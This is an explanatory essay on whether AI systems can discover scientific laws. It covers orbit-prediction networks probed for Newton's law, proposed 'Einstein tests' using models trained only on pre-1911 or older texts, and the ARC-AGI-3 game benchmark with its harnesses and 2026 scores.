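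On 50 test sets outside the training range, the probe's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A linear probe on the raw positions reached only 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for some of the probe's accuracy. For a fully fine-tuned network, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the network's internal record of speed and distance, but not of mass. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

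Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted simulated supernovas poorly. A linear probe for energy reached a correlation of at most 0.21. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71 because the network learned the task during the test.

This is a serious criticism of the method, but it doesn't explain all of the original result. Narrow data could explain the poor predictions for our solar system, which has only one star, but Vafa and colleagues took the five formulas from a larger experiment in which the stars had many different masses. The linear probe was also inexact, with an average error of 24.5%, and the formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from it had a 1/r² term plus other terms that do not belong in Newton's law.

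The two groups also measured different things. A linear probe shows that the network contains information about force, but not that the network uses it. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the network uses that information when it learns a new task from a few examples. Using the information this way is closer to having a law, because a law is meant to apply to new cases.

### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's force

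Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the features of the network that kept the force law from appearing. They made three changes:

- **Continuous coordinates.** In the original design, every bin started out as a random list of numbers, so nothing told the network that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Training on 20 billion tokens only partly repaired this. When Liu and colleagues tried to read coordinates from the original network's representation of the bins, R² was about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They replaced the bins with ordinary decimal numbers.
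- **Noisy training data.** With decimal numbers, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into its star or flew off into space. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.
- **A short memory.** They reduced the number of past positions the network could see from 100 to two.

The third change determined which law the network learned. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force, and for the quantities that describe an ellipse:

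| Past positions the network could see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Simple arithmetic explains the difference. If a planet moves from A to B in one time step, then without gravity it would reach 2B − A in the next. Gravity shifts it from there by roughly a(Δt)², where a is its acceleration and Δt is the length of the step. In the simulation, a planet at distance 1 has an acceleration of 1 and each step lasts 0.2, so the shift is 0.04. A network given only A and B has to compute this shift, which is proportional to the force, while a network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

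The network with the long memory had therefore learned Kepler's law instead of Newton's. It also made better predictions than the Newtonian network, because noise in a few positions has little effect on an ellipse fitted to 100 of them. Training a network only to predict can thus favour the less general law. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post on the same work, Liu points out that many different models can do equally well at a single task, and suggests training on more varied systems, including chaotic ones, where Newton's laws still hold but fitting ellipses fails.

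Limiting the network's memory to two positions gave it a large hint, because Liu and colleagues chose that number knowing that Newton's law needs only two. Two positions were enough only because every simulated planet orbited the same star, which made the force depend on position alone. If the stars had different masses, the network would need at least a third position to determine how strongly each one pulls. The training data therefore did not require the network to account for mass. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that a linear probe finds only what the experimenter already knows to look for, and that the network does not produce an equation.

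They describe their three assumptions as simple and general, but add that without them "it is impossible to learn" the law. That claim is too strong if it means that ordinary networks contain no trace of force, since Internò and colleagues found an approximate version. The exact law has so far appeared only when people built in more of the answer.

### Building in more of the physics

An earlier project recovered the law itself, but with much more physics built into the network. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) trained a network on 30 years of real movements of the Sun, planets and large moons. One part of the network calculated the force between each pair of bodies. Symbolic regression on that part gave Newton's law of gravitation, and the training also recovered the masses. Vafa and colleagues point out that the design already included Newton's laws of motion,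 so the network had to find only the masses and the formula for the force.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tried smaller additions to a network much like the original one. In one version, they also trained the network to output each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that combines mass, speed and distance and stays constant as a planet orbits its star. This reduced the squared error in predicted positions, averaged over five training runs, from 0.86 to 0.14 in units of the Earth–Sun distance squared. Physicists had supplied the concept, as they had for AI Feynman.

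More accurate predictions were not always more consistent with physics. In another version, Christou and colleagues built in the distances and relative motions between bodies. This cut the error from 0.20 to 0.06, but angular momentum drifted more along the predicted orbits than before. A third version was best at learning the direction of the force from 25 examples per orbit. It scored 0.54 on average, compared with 0.34 for the plain network, on a scale where 1 means that every predicted force points in the right direction. Even 0.54 is a poor score, because the force on a planet simply points towards the star.

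The same gap exists outside astronomy. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn an internal simulation of their surroundings and use it to control simple machines, such as a cart balancing a pole. Some agents did the task well even though their simulations went wrong within a few steps. In one agent, other trained parts were compensating. When the researchers removed those parts and let the simulation alone guide the agent, versions that had learned from images scored much lower on two of the three tasks, while versions that had received exact positions and velocities did about as well as before.

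Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) conclude in *From Observation to Insight* that prediction alone is not discovery and that researchers should design networks around reusable mechanisms. The orbit experiments support the first claim but only partly support the second, because the designs that came closest to Newton's law also left the network the least to discover.

### From small networks to large models

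The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* drew a much broader conclusion, presenting the orbit experiment as a possible major setback for AGI. Vafa was more cautious in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, saying that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go".

The orbit network was much smaller than a large language model and was trained on one kind of data for one task. GPT-3 had about 1,600 times as many weights in 2020. The idea of force could help the orbit network only with that one task, while a model trained on many subjects has more chances to reuse a concept. The orbit network could only output positions, whereas a language model can write down a hypothesis and, with suitable tools, test it by running a program.

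Large pretrained models and the orbit-predicting network have similar training objectives. Teoh, Tomar and Ahn (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, explain that next-token prediction does not inherently push a transformer to compress earlier tokens into a compact state with consistent rules. When they also trained transformers to predict their own next internal state, planning and reasoning improved. Pretraining a large model on next tokens alone has the same weakness, though varied data may partly make up for it.

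Vafa and colleagues also tested three large models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and had to predict the strength at the other 440. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Most of their predictions were poor. Newton's law appears in many texts that such models learn from, so the models probably knew it but failed to recognise that it applied. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three companies have since released much stronger models.

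In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, Panchekha gave ChatGPT Pro a harder problem. He simulated 30 years of observations of the Sun and Mars from Earth, removed the labels, and told the model that the data came from a "nanocircuit" experiment and had a simple geometrical explanation. After 67 minutes, the model had found the main periods in the data and considered a combination of two circles, which is roughly Copernicus's model, but it had not found Kepler's ellipses. This was a single run. Panchekha says he may have made the problem too hard by not saying that the angles were measured on a sphere, but his overall impression is that the problem can be solved and was just too hard for that model.

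Accurate prediction, then, does not guarantee that a network has learned the most general law behind its data. But in the original experiment, Kepler's laws were enough to predict the orbits. Vafa and colleagues had left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit in their 10 million solar systems was a perfect ellipse. In the real solar system, such pulls made Uranus stray from its expected path, and Le Verrier used the deviations to work out where Neptune was. A closer test of discovery would train a network on perfect ellipses, then give it a few orbits that deviate from them, and check whether it switches from fitting ellipses to calculating forces.

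## Models trained only on old texts: the Einstein test

The networks in the orbit experiments could not have learned Newton's law from text, but they also lacked the other ideas Newton had to work with. A language model trained on everything written before a discovery, and nothing later, would have the ideas of the time without having seen the discovery. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Demis Hassabis proposed using such a model to test for AGI. It would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911, to see whether it arrived at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

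### Other versions of the test

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, had suggested something similar in 2025 in *The Einstein AI model*. He describes going from straight-A student to mediocre researcher because he was good at predicting exam questions and bad at doubting what he had learned. Wolf thinks AI benchmarks reward the same talent, so he would instead give a model a recent discovery that it cannot know about yet and see whether it starts asking the right questions. He would not count an unusually elegant proof, which he expected AI to produce soon, as an Einstein-level breakthrough, but he might count a proposal for a whole new area of mathematics.

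In May 2026 David Harel of the Weizmann Institute, David Benrimoh of McGill University and three colleagues published rules for an "Einstein Test":

1. A committee picks a historical breakthrough and gathers what people knew before it.
2. The system may train on this material, and has no other outside knowledge.
3. The testers describe the problem that scientists of the time faced.
4. The system may request experiments. Experts supply the results if the experiment was possible at the time, and otherwise the system can design a different one.
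5. The run ends when the system announces that it has succeeded, insists on a wrong answer or gives up.

To pass, the system must produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. The fourth rule improves on Hassabis's short description because it lets the system test a hypothesis against its rivals instead of only writing one down.

### What a model could read by 1911

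The choice of cutoff year matters because a model with a 1911 cutoff could have read much of the work that led to general relativity. Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita published the mathematics of curved spaces in 1900. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and Hermann Minkowski joined space and time into a four-dimensional spacetime in 1908. In 1911, Einstein used the equivalence principle to predict that the Sun bends starlight. The model could also have read the figures for Mercury's orbit.

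Zahavy thinks a language model cannot come up with Einstein's assumptions, but with a 1911 cutoff the most important one is already in the training text. A model that passed the test would therefore not refute him, even though it would still have to treat gravity as the curvature of spacetime and find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years. A cutoff of 1906 would test his claim more directly.

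The language of the text also matters. Those four publications were in German or French, and the largest models of old text so far were trained mostly on English.

### Michael Hla's model

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, chose an earlier cutoff. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment and descriptions of physical effects such as the photoelectric effect, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily that draws on a September feature in *Nature*.

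In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light frees more electrons but doesn't give them more energy, whereas higher-frequency light does. In 1905 Einstein explained this by proposing that light comes in separate units, each with the energy hν that Planck had introduced. An electron absorbs one unit and uses at least an energy W to escape from the metal, so it leaves with at most hν − W.

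One answer from Hla's model described light as breaking up into a great many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's idea, but the reported answer doesn't link a pulse's energy to its frequency, the link that made the idea a testable law. The training texts may also have helped, since Isaac Newton had argued for particles of light in 1704. Zhang reports that the model mostly failed, producing plausible phrases in the style of old physics books without connecting the phenomena.

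The elevator prompt was an even bigger hint than the photoelectric one. It described the scene that led Einstein to the equivalence principle, but the model still did not arrive at general relativity.

But it was a very weak model. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) tested it before any further training, under the name GPT-1900, alongside other models trained on old text. One test was ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren, unrelated to ARC-AGI. Most questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

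| Model | Latest text | Weights | ARC, easy questions | ARC, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 (Hla) | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM (Luo and colleagues) | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the hard questions. Some of the questions are about things that nobody knew in 1900, so the scores understate the ability of models trained on old texts. Even so, nobody would expect a model with these scores to discover quantum mechanics, so its failure is very weak evidence about what a stronger model would do.

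### talkie, a model from 1930

The strongest old-text model in the table is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. They chose that date because American works of that age are out of copyright.

By 1930 both relativity and quantum mechanics were in print, so talkie can't take Hassabis's test as he described it. Levine and colleagues suggest later targets, such as Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. The results they published in April concern simpler abilities.

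In one experiment, researchers gave models trained only on old texts a few functions written in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at every problem. The old-text models did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, but they improved slowly and steadily as the researchers scaled them up. All their correct programs were either one line long or small changes to an example.

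In the best example, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it had to write the function that decodes the message. It copied the encoding function and changed one plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a sign that the model understands inverse functions, a concept mathematicians already had in 1930. If Levine and colleagues are right, the model applied an old concept in a notation that did not exist when its training text was written. That is a small case of the fifth step, applying knowledge to new cases, but it falls far short of forming a new concept.

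### Too little old text

Old-text models are weak mainly because there is not enough old text in usable form. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens, going through them about two and a half times. Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, was trained on 80 billion. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model about the size of Hla's, was trained on about 36 trillion. Physics is a small part of the old material. Harvard's digitized books, which cover every subject, make up nearly 98% of the TypewriterLM text, and the papers of the Royal Society make up 0.13%.

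The training text also contains many errors, because nothing was published digitally before 1930 and software has to read every page from a scan. Levine and colleagues trained models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. A model trained on the raw output of conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on text that people had typed out. Simple automatic corrections raised this to about 70%.

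They estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They also planned to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still listed talkie among the largest models of its kind. *Wieszcz-XIX*, an October paper on a model trained on pre-1918 Polish texts, lists no larger model. Its Polish corpus has only 3.1 billion words.

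So today's training methods may not allow the purest form of Hassabis's test to be run on a model as strong as those of late 2026. If a small model passed, that would be strong evidence that language models can make such discoveries, but its failure would show little about larger models, just as GPT-2's failure at arithmetic showed little about its successors. Reinforcement learning on mathematical problems might strengthen a model trained on old texts without teaching it any later physics, as long as the problems contained no modern ideas.

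Someone who read for four hours a day at 300 words a minute would get through fewer than 800 million words in 30 years. Einstein therefore learned from far less text than even TypewriterLM, though he also had teachers, experiments and everyday experience of the physical world. If a model needs trillions of tokens before it can reason well about physics, it falls short of Chollet's standard of efficient learning, whatever it later discovers.

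### Later knowledge leaking in

Discarding every document dated after the cutoff still leaves some later knowledge in the training data. Library catalogues contain wrong dates, and a modern edition of an old book may have a new introduction or footnotes. Luo and colleagues found that an earlier model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google".

Levine and colleagues filtered their texts with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases. An earlier version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the American president in 1936 and list the laws he had signed. The final version can still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Newer scanning software does not solve this problem, because it uses language models that sometimes insert modern facts into the old text.

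Modern knowledge can also get in after pretraining, when developers teach the model to hold a conversation. Levine and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's answers, then trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of an internet list after this kind of grading. Luo and colleagues were stricter and limited every answer in their training examples to words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a few common ones such as "the". But Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, so even this model had some modern input.

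The usual check for leaks is to measure how surprising descriptions of events from different years are to a model. Luo and colleagues did this for 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, dividing each description's total surprisal in bits by its length in bytes so that long and short descriptions were comparable. Surprisal was higher for events after the old-text models' cutoffs, but changed little over time for Meta's Llama 3.1, which was trained on text about all the events. Levine and colleagues found a similar rise for talkie, strongest for the 1950s and 1960s.

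This shows that the cutoff has an effect, but it can't rule out leaks. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a model of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff, ran a similar check using histories written after that date. Surprise also rose for models without the cutoff, including one trained on the very history used in the test. Style and subject matter also change over time, so later writing will be less predictable to any model trained mostly on old text. An average over thousands of events would also miss a single page about curved spacetime, which could be enough to spoil a test of general relativity.

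Telling a modern model to forget later knowledge would be much easier than training one only on old texts. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) studies such prompts, including one that gives the model a memory cutoff date and tells it to assume that it never learned anything later. *Time Machine Experiments* warns that this does not reliably work, especially when the later knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model could avoid mentioning Einstein and still favor the approach that succeeded, because its training data included that outcome.

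In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues instead disguise the discovery by rewriting landmark results as puzzles without the technical vocabulary. They then test whether a modern model can reconstruct the solution. This allows researchers to test the strongest models available, but the stronger the model, the more likely it is to recognise the original problem.

### Hints and judges

Even with perfectly clean training data, the person who writes the prompt can do part of the model's task. In 1911 astronomers knew of several unexplained motions. The Moon, for instance, kept straying from its predicted position, which turned out to be because the Earth spins slightly unevenly, not because spacetime is curved. Someone who mentions Mercury in the prompt and leaves out the Moon has already done the second of the five steps, deciding what matters.

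Harel, Benrimoh and colleagues want testers to avoid highlighting facts that only hindsight shows to be important. But in their own example for special relativity, testers ask the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed time dilation by 1905. It is a consequence of Einstein's theory, so asking about it reveals a large part of the answer.

The safest prompt would therefore mention no anomaly and ask only what is wrong with current physics. It would also produce a very wide range of answers, which somebody would have to judge. A judge who knows about light quanta will notice the word "pulses" in a page of nonsense, though a physicist of 1900 might well have ignored it.

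Repeated attempts make a lucky match more likely. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of writing something that resembles the right theory by luck, the chance of at least one match in 1,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the judge then picks out that attempt, the judge has made the discovery. The model should therefore have to choose its own best answer before anyone sees the candidates.

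In 1911 Einstein calculated that light passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory of general relativity gives about 1.75, roughly twice as much. A model that only repeated what it had read would give the smaller figure, so a correct derivation of the larger one would be hard to attribute to recall, as long as no later texts had leaked into the training data.

Formal equivalence is a less reliable standard than it sounds. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared the travel times of light along two perpendicular paths. They expected the Earth's movement through the ether, the medium thought to carry light, to cause a difference, but found none. Hendrik Lorentz suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink just enough to hide the difference. By 1904 he had almost the same equations that Einstein published the following year, but he kept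 the ether and did not treat the time measured by a moving clock as real time. A machine that reproduced Lorentz's theory might pass a test of equivalence without having the new concept.

### Whether the physicists of 1911 would have passed

Most physicists had the result of the ether experiment for 18 years without drawing Einstein's conclusion from it. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* points out that many of them, including Michelson, preferred to think that something was concealing the ether. This was defensible, since Le Verrier had predicted Neptune by keeping a successful theory and adding one assumption.

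General relativity was harder still. More than a thousand physicists held university posts in 1911 and had the same journals as Einstein. Several worked on new theories of gravity, but only Einstein reached general relativity by himself. The mathematician David Hilbert in Göttingen came close in November 1915, but Einstein had lectured there on his unfinished theory that summer. Nearly everyone alive at the time, physicists included, would therefore have failed Hassabis's test. They all had general intelligence in the ordinary sense, so failing the test would not prove that a machine lacks it. The test does fit strong AI defined as the full range of human ability, since that range includes Einstein's.

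Einstein himself needed several attempts at his new theory of gravitation. *Četiri četvrtka u ratnom Berlinu* (Markovic, 2026) recounts how he addressed the Prussian Academy on four consecutive Thursdays. He presented the theory on 4 November 1915, revised it on the 11th, showed that it explained Mercury's orbit on the 18th, and changed the equations again on the 25th. Under the rules that Harel, Benrimoh and colleagues propose, a run ends when the system gives a wrong answer and asserts that it is right, so Einstein's run would have ended on 4 November.

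## Games with unstated rules: ARC-AGI-3

The Einstein test is hard to run cleanly because the discovery is already in print and a judge has to decide what counts as making it. Games with invented, secret rules avoid most of these problems, since no model can have read about the rules and no judge has to decide whether it has won. ARC Prize released a set of such games, called ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026.

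### How the games work

A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game allows at most seven kinds of action: five keys, an undo key, and a click on any cell. The game waits for each move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody tells the player what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win.

According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper in which ARC Prize presents the test, the designers built the games, like the earlier ARC puzzles, using only basic notions: objects persist and collide, one shape can lie inside another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Each game combines several mechanics and has at least six levels. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones.

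The designers checked the games for novelty with a rough version of description length. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also had programs press keys at random, to make sure nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

ARC Prize then paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people played each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first encounter with it. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. ARC Prize often says humans can solve 100% of the games. This is true of people as a group, but a typical tester would not finish them all.

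The final set has 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models and keeps the other 55 for its own competition. The private games are harder, and most of their mechanics do not appear in the public ones.

The two earlier versions were the grid puzzles used in much recent work on program induction. Chollet published the first in 2019, and language models' scores on it rose only from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, OpenAI's o3, which had been trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7% in December 2024, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 24%. By then ARC Prize suspected that the format had become too familiar.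 In its test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly named the colours that ARC puzzles assign to the numbers 3 and 6, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor ARC.

### Counting moves

The score for ARC-AGI-3 is called relative human action efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of moves an agent needs to finish a level, a, with the number a person needs, h:

level score = min(1.15, h/a)²

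If a person finishes a level in 20 moves and an agent takes 40, h/a is 0.5 and the agent scores 0.5², or 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. ARC Prize also stops a model once it has made five times as many moves as the human, so the lowest score for a finished level is about 4%. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from raising the score for a whole game.

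Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more. An agent that matches the human pace on the first five levels of a six-level game but fails the last one scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/21, or 71%. The total score is the average over all games, with each game capped at 100%.

The human baseline is the median among the testers who finished the level. It excludes people who gave up, so a score of 100% is well above what a typical person would get. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

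Only moves made in the game count against an agent's score, so it can think for hours, write programs and simulate thousands of possible moves without lowering it. Moves are a sensible measure of experience, the resource that matters most in Chollet's definition of intelligence, but they leave out the expense. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while the human testers earned at most about $20 a game.

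### From under 1% to nearly 100%

At launch, ARC Prize called ARC-AGI-3 the only general test of agents that no system had come close to mastering. That remained true for less than six months. The scores below are for the semi-private games. The standard harness keeps only the model's own notes, while the "provider adapter" also keeps the model's reasoning between moves and summarises long histories.

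| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median tester on 96% of levels. With the standard harness, a run at maximum effort cost less than one at medium effort ($26,098 versus $48,090) and scored higher (62.7% versus 38.6%), because the model finished games in fewer moves.

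ARC Prize announced the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December. Entrants had to run open-source systems on limited hardware without internet access, which ruled out the strongest commercial models. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 contest with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%, and that three other teams also passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

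*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top entries, which used a compressed version of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open Chinese model. The entry ran on a single graphics card for nine hours and scored 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard, which is separate from the final ranking. In March, the best commercial models had scored below 1%.

### Writing down the rules

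The first successful agents played without trying to understand the games. In a trial competition in the summer of 2025, the winner scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the screen. It tried as many of these actions as possible so that it could find a winning combination by chance.

The strong agents of 2026 work out the rules. The clearest example is Schema, a harness that Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built around existing language models. It organises play into four operations:

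1. **Hypothesise.** The model writes a program that turns the grid into objects with properties, and predicts what the screen will show after any given action.
2. **Check.** The harness runs this program on every move made so far and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. **Plan.** The agent searches inside the program for a sequence of moves that reaches a target, which uses up no moves in the real game. The target can be winning the level, or a situation that would test a doubtful rule.
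4. **Act.** The harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops as soon as the game departs from the prediction.

In the public game LS20, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. In one case the program predicted the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue. The harness dropped the rest of the plan and returned the unexpected result to the model, which could then look for what had changed the colour.

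The first operation includes choosing the variables, a step that people had always done for BACON and its successors. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues compare this step to a physicist deciding what a law should be about before writing one down. The model receives 4,096 numbers for each screen and has to decide which of them form an object and which of its properties matter.

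With Claude Fable 5, Schema scored 99.2% on the 25 public games, compared with 58.7% for the same model in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary programming tool. It used 57% as many moves as humans did. These were the easier games, and ARC Prize did not verify the score. The Schema harness also worked on other tests. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, an agent using GPT-6 Astra learned that a player on ice keeps sliding until something stops it. About 25,000 moves later, it came to a new ice maze, added the layout to its program and found a 38-move route, on which every move turned out as the program had predicted.

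GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules even without a harness built for that purpose, and ARC Prize found that it invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. Frieder's entry relied on plain files, where each agent recorded confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts.

### Which parts an agent needs

To find out which parts of Schema mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time. They used Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games in which people needed the most moves:

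| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without planning inside the program | 59.2% |
| With rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping when a prediction fails | 52.4% |

The largest loss came from ignoring failed predictions. On one level of LS20, the player runs out of energy unless it visits refuelling stations, each of which works only once. The version of the agent without the automatic stop assumed it could reuse them. It made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's moves came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

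Checking the whole record matters because a revision that explains some observations better can fail on others. In a game with mirrors, an agent without this check revised its program to explain the current level better, and the share of all past moves that the program explained fell from 97.7% to 65.2%. Hall's exponent had the same fault, since it explained Mercury but made the results for other planets worse.

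Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, ran a similar study in July with two OpenAI models on all 25 public games. The first version of the agent had to keep a description of the game in words. The second also had to write the rules as a program, the third had to keep simplifying the program as well, and the fourth had to reproduce every recorded screen exactly. "High" and "extra high" are settings for how long the model thinks:

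| Model and effort | Words only | Program | Program, simplified | Simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

The version with checking came first in all four rows, but a program alone did worse than words in three of them. In Schema, by contrast, replacing the program with prose lowered the score by 14 points. The two studies agree more than this difference suggests, because an unchecked program in Schema scored only 3.5 points more than prose. Much of a program's value therefore seems to come from the agent's ability to test it automatically. Rodionov's words-only agents could also write short throwaway programs whenever they wanted. He ran each combination only once per game,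 so the smaller differences may be chance.

A better model helped more than any of these additions. With words only, the score rose by 38 points from the weakest setting to the strongest, while the full set of additions added between 2 and 13 points. In a follow-up, Rodionov ran GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort with the words-only version, and it finished every public level in 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The version with checking did even better and also succeeded at a lower effort setting.

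Some successful agents keep a complete record instead of a model of the game. Alexis Fox and colleagues won first place for papers in the 2026 competition with a method that stores everything the agent has seen and done and lets it search this record by writing code. Strands Agents, which develops agent software, used the method and says it achieved scores similar to Schema's with about a fifth of the tokens.

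An agent therefore needs an accurate record of what happened and a way to compare its ideas with that record. Whether those ideas are written as a program matters less as the model gets stronger.

### Memory or help

The same model scored both 62.7% and 99.9%, so it is important to know what a harness contributes. At first, ARC Prize would use only a very simple harness for official scores. In its published instructions, it told the model only that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and how to send its next move.

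ARC Prize had good reason to be strict. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried these on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game it scored 0% either way. The harness's builders had apparently put their own understanding of some games into it. To illustrate the problem, ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

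OpenAI objected in July that the official harness handicapped its models. The harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once this history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use, one that keeps the reasoning and another that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

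Chollet largely accepted this. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that are available to every customer, as long as testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

Preserved reasoning is a form of memory, and the testers in San Francisco could also remember why they had made their last move, so the higher scores are the fairer comparison with people. The standard score is still useful because it measures how well a model chooses what to write down for itself. Claude Fable 5.2's lead on it suggests that models differ in this skill.

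Schema is a harder case because it supplies a method. It contains no facts about any game, but its designers devised a cycle of hypothesis, check and experiment, and the harness requires the model to follow it when the model might otherwise have continued without it. If Schema were the only system to succeed, much of the credit would belong to its designers. GPT-6 Astra's results with general settings weaken the case for crediting them.

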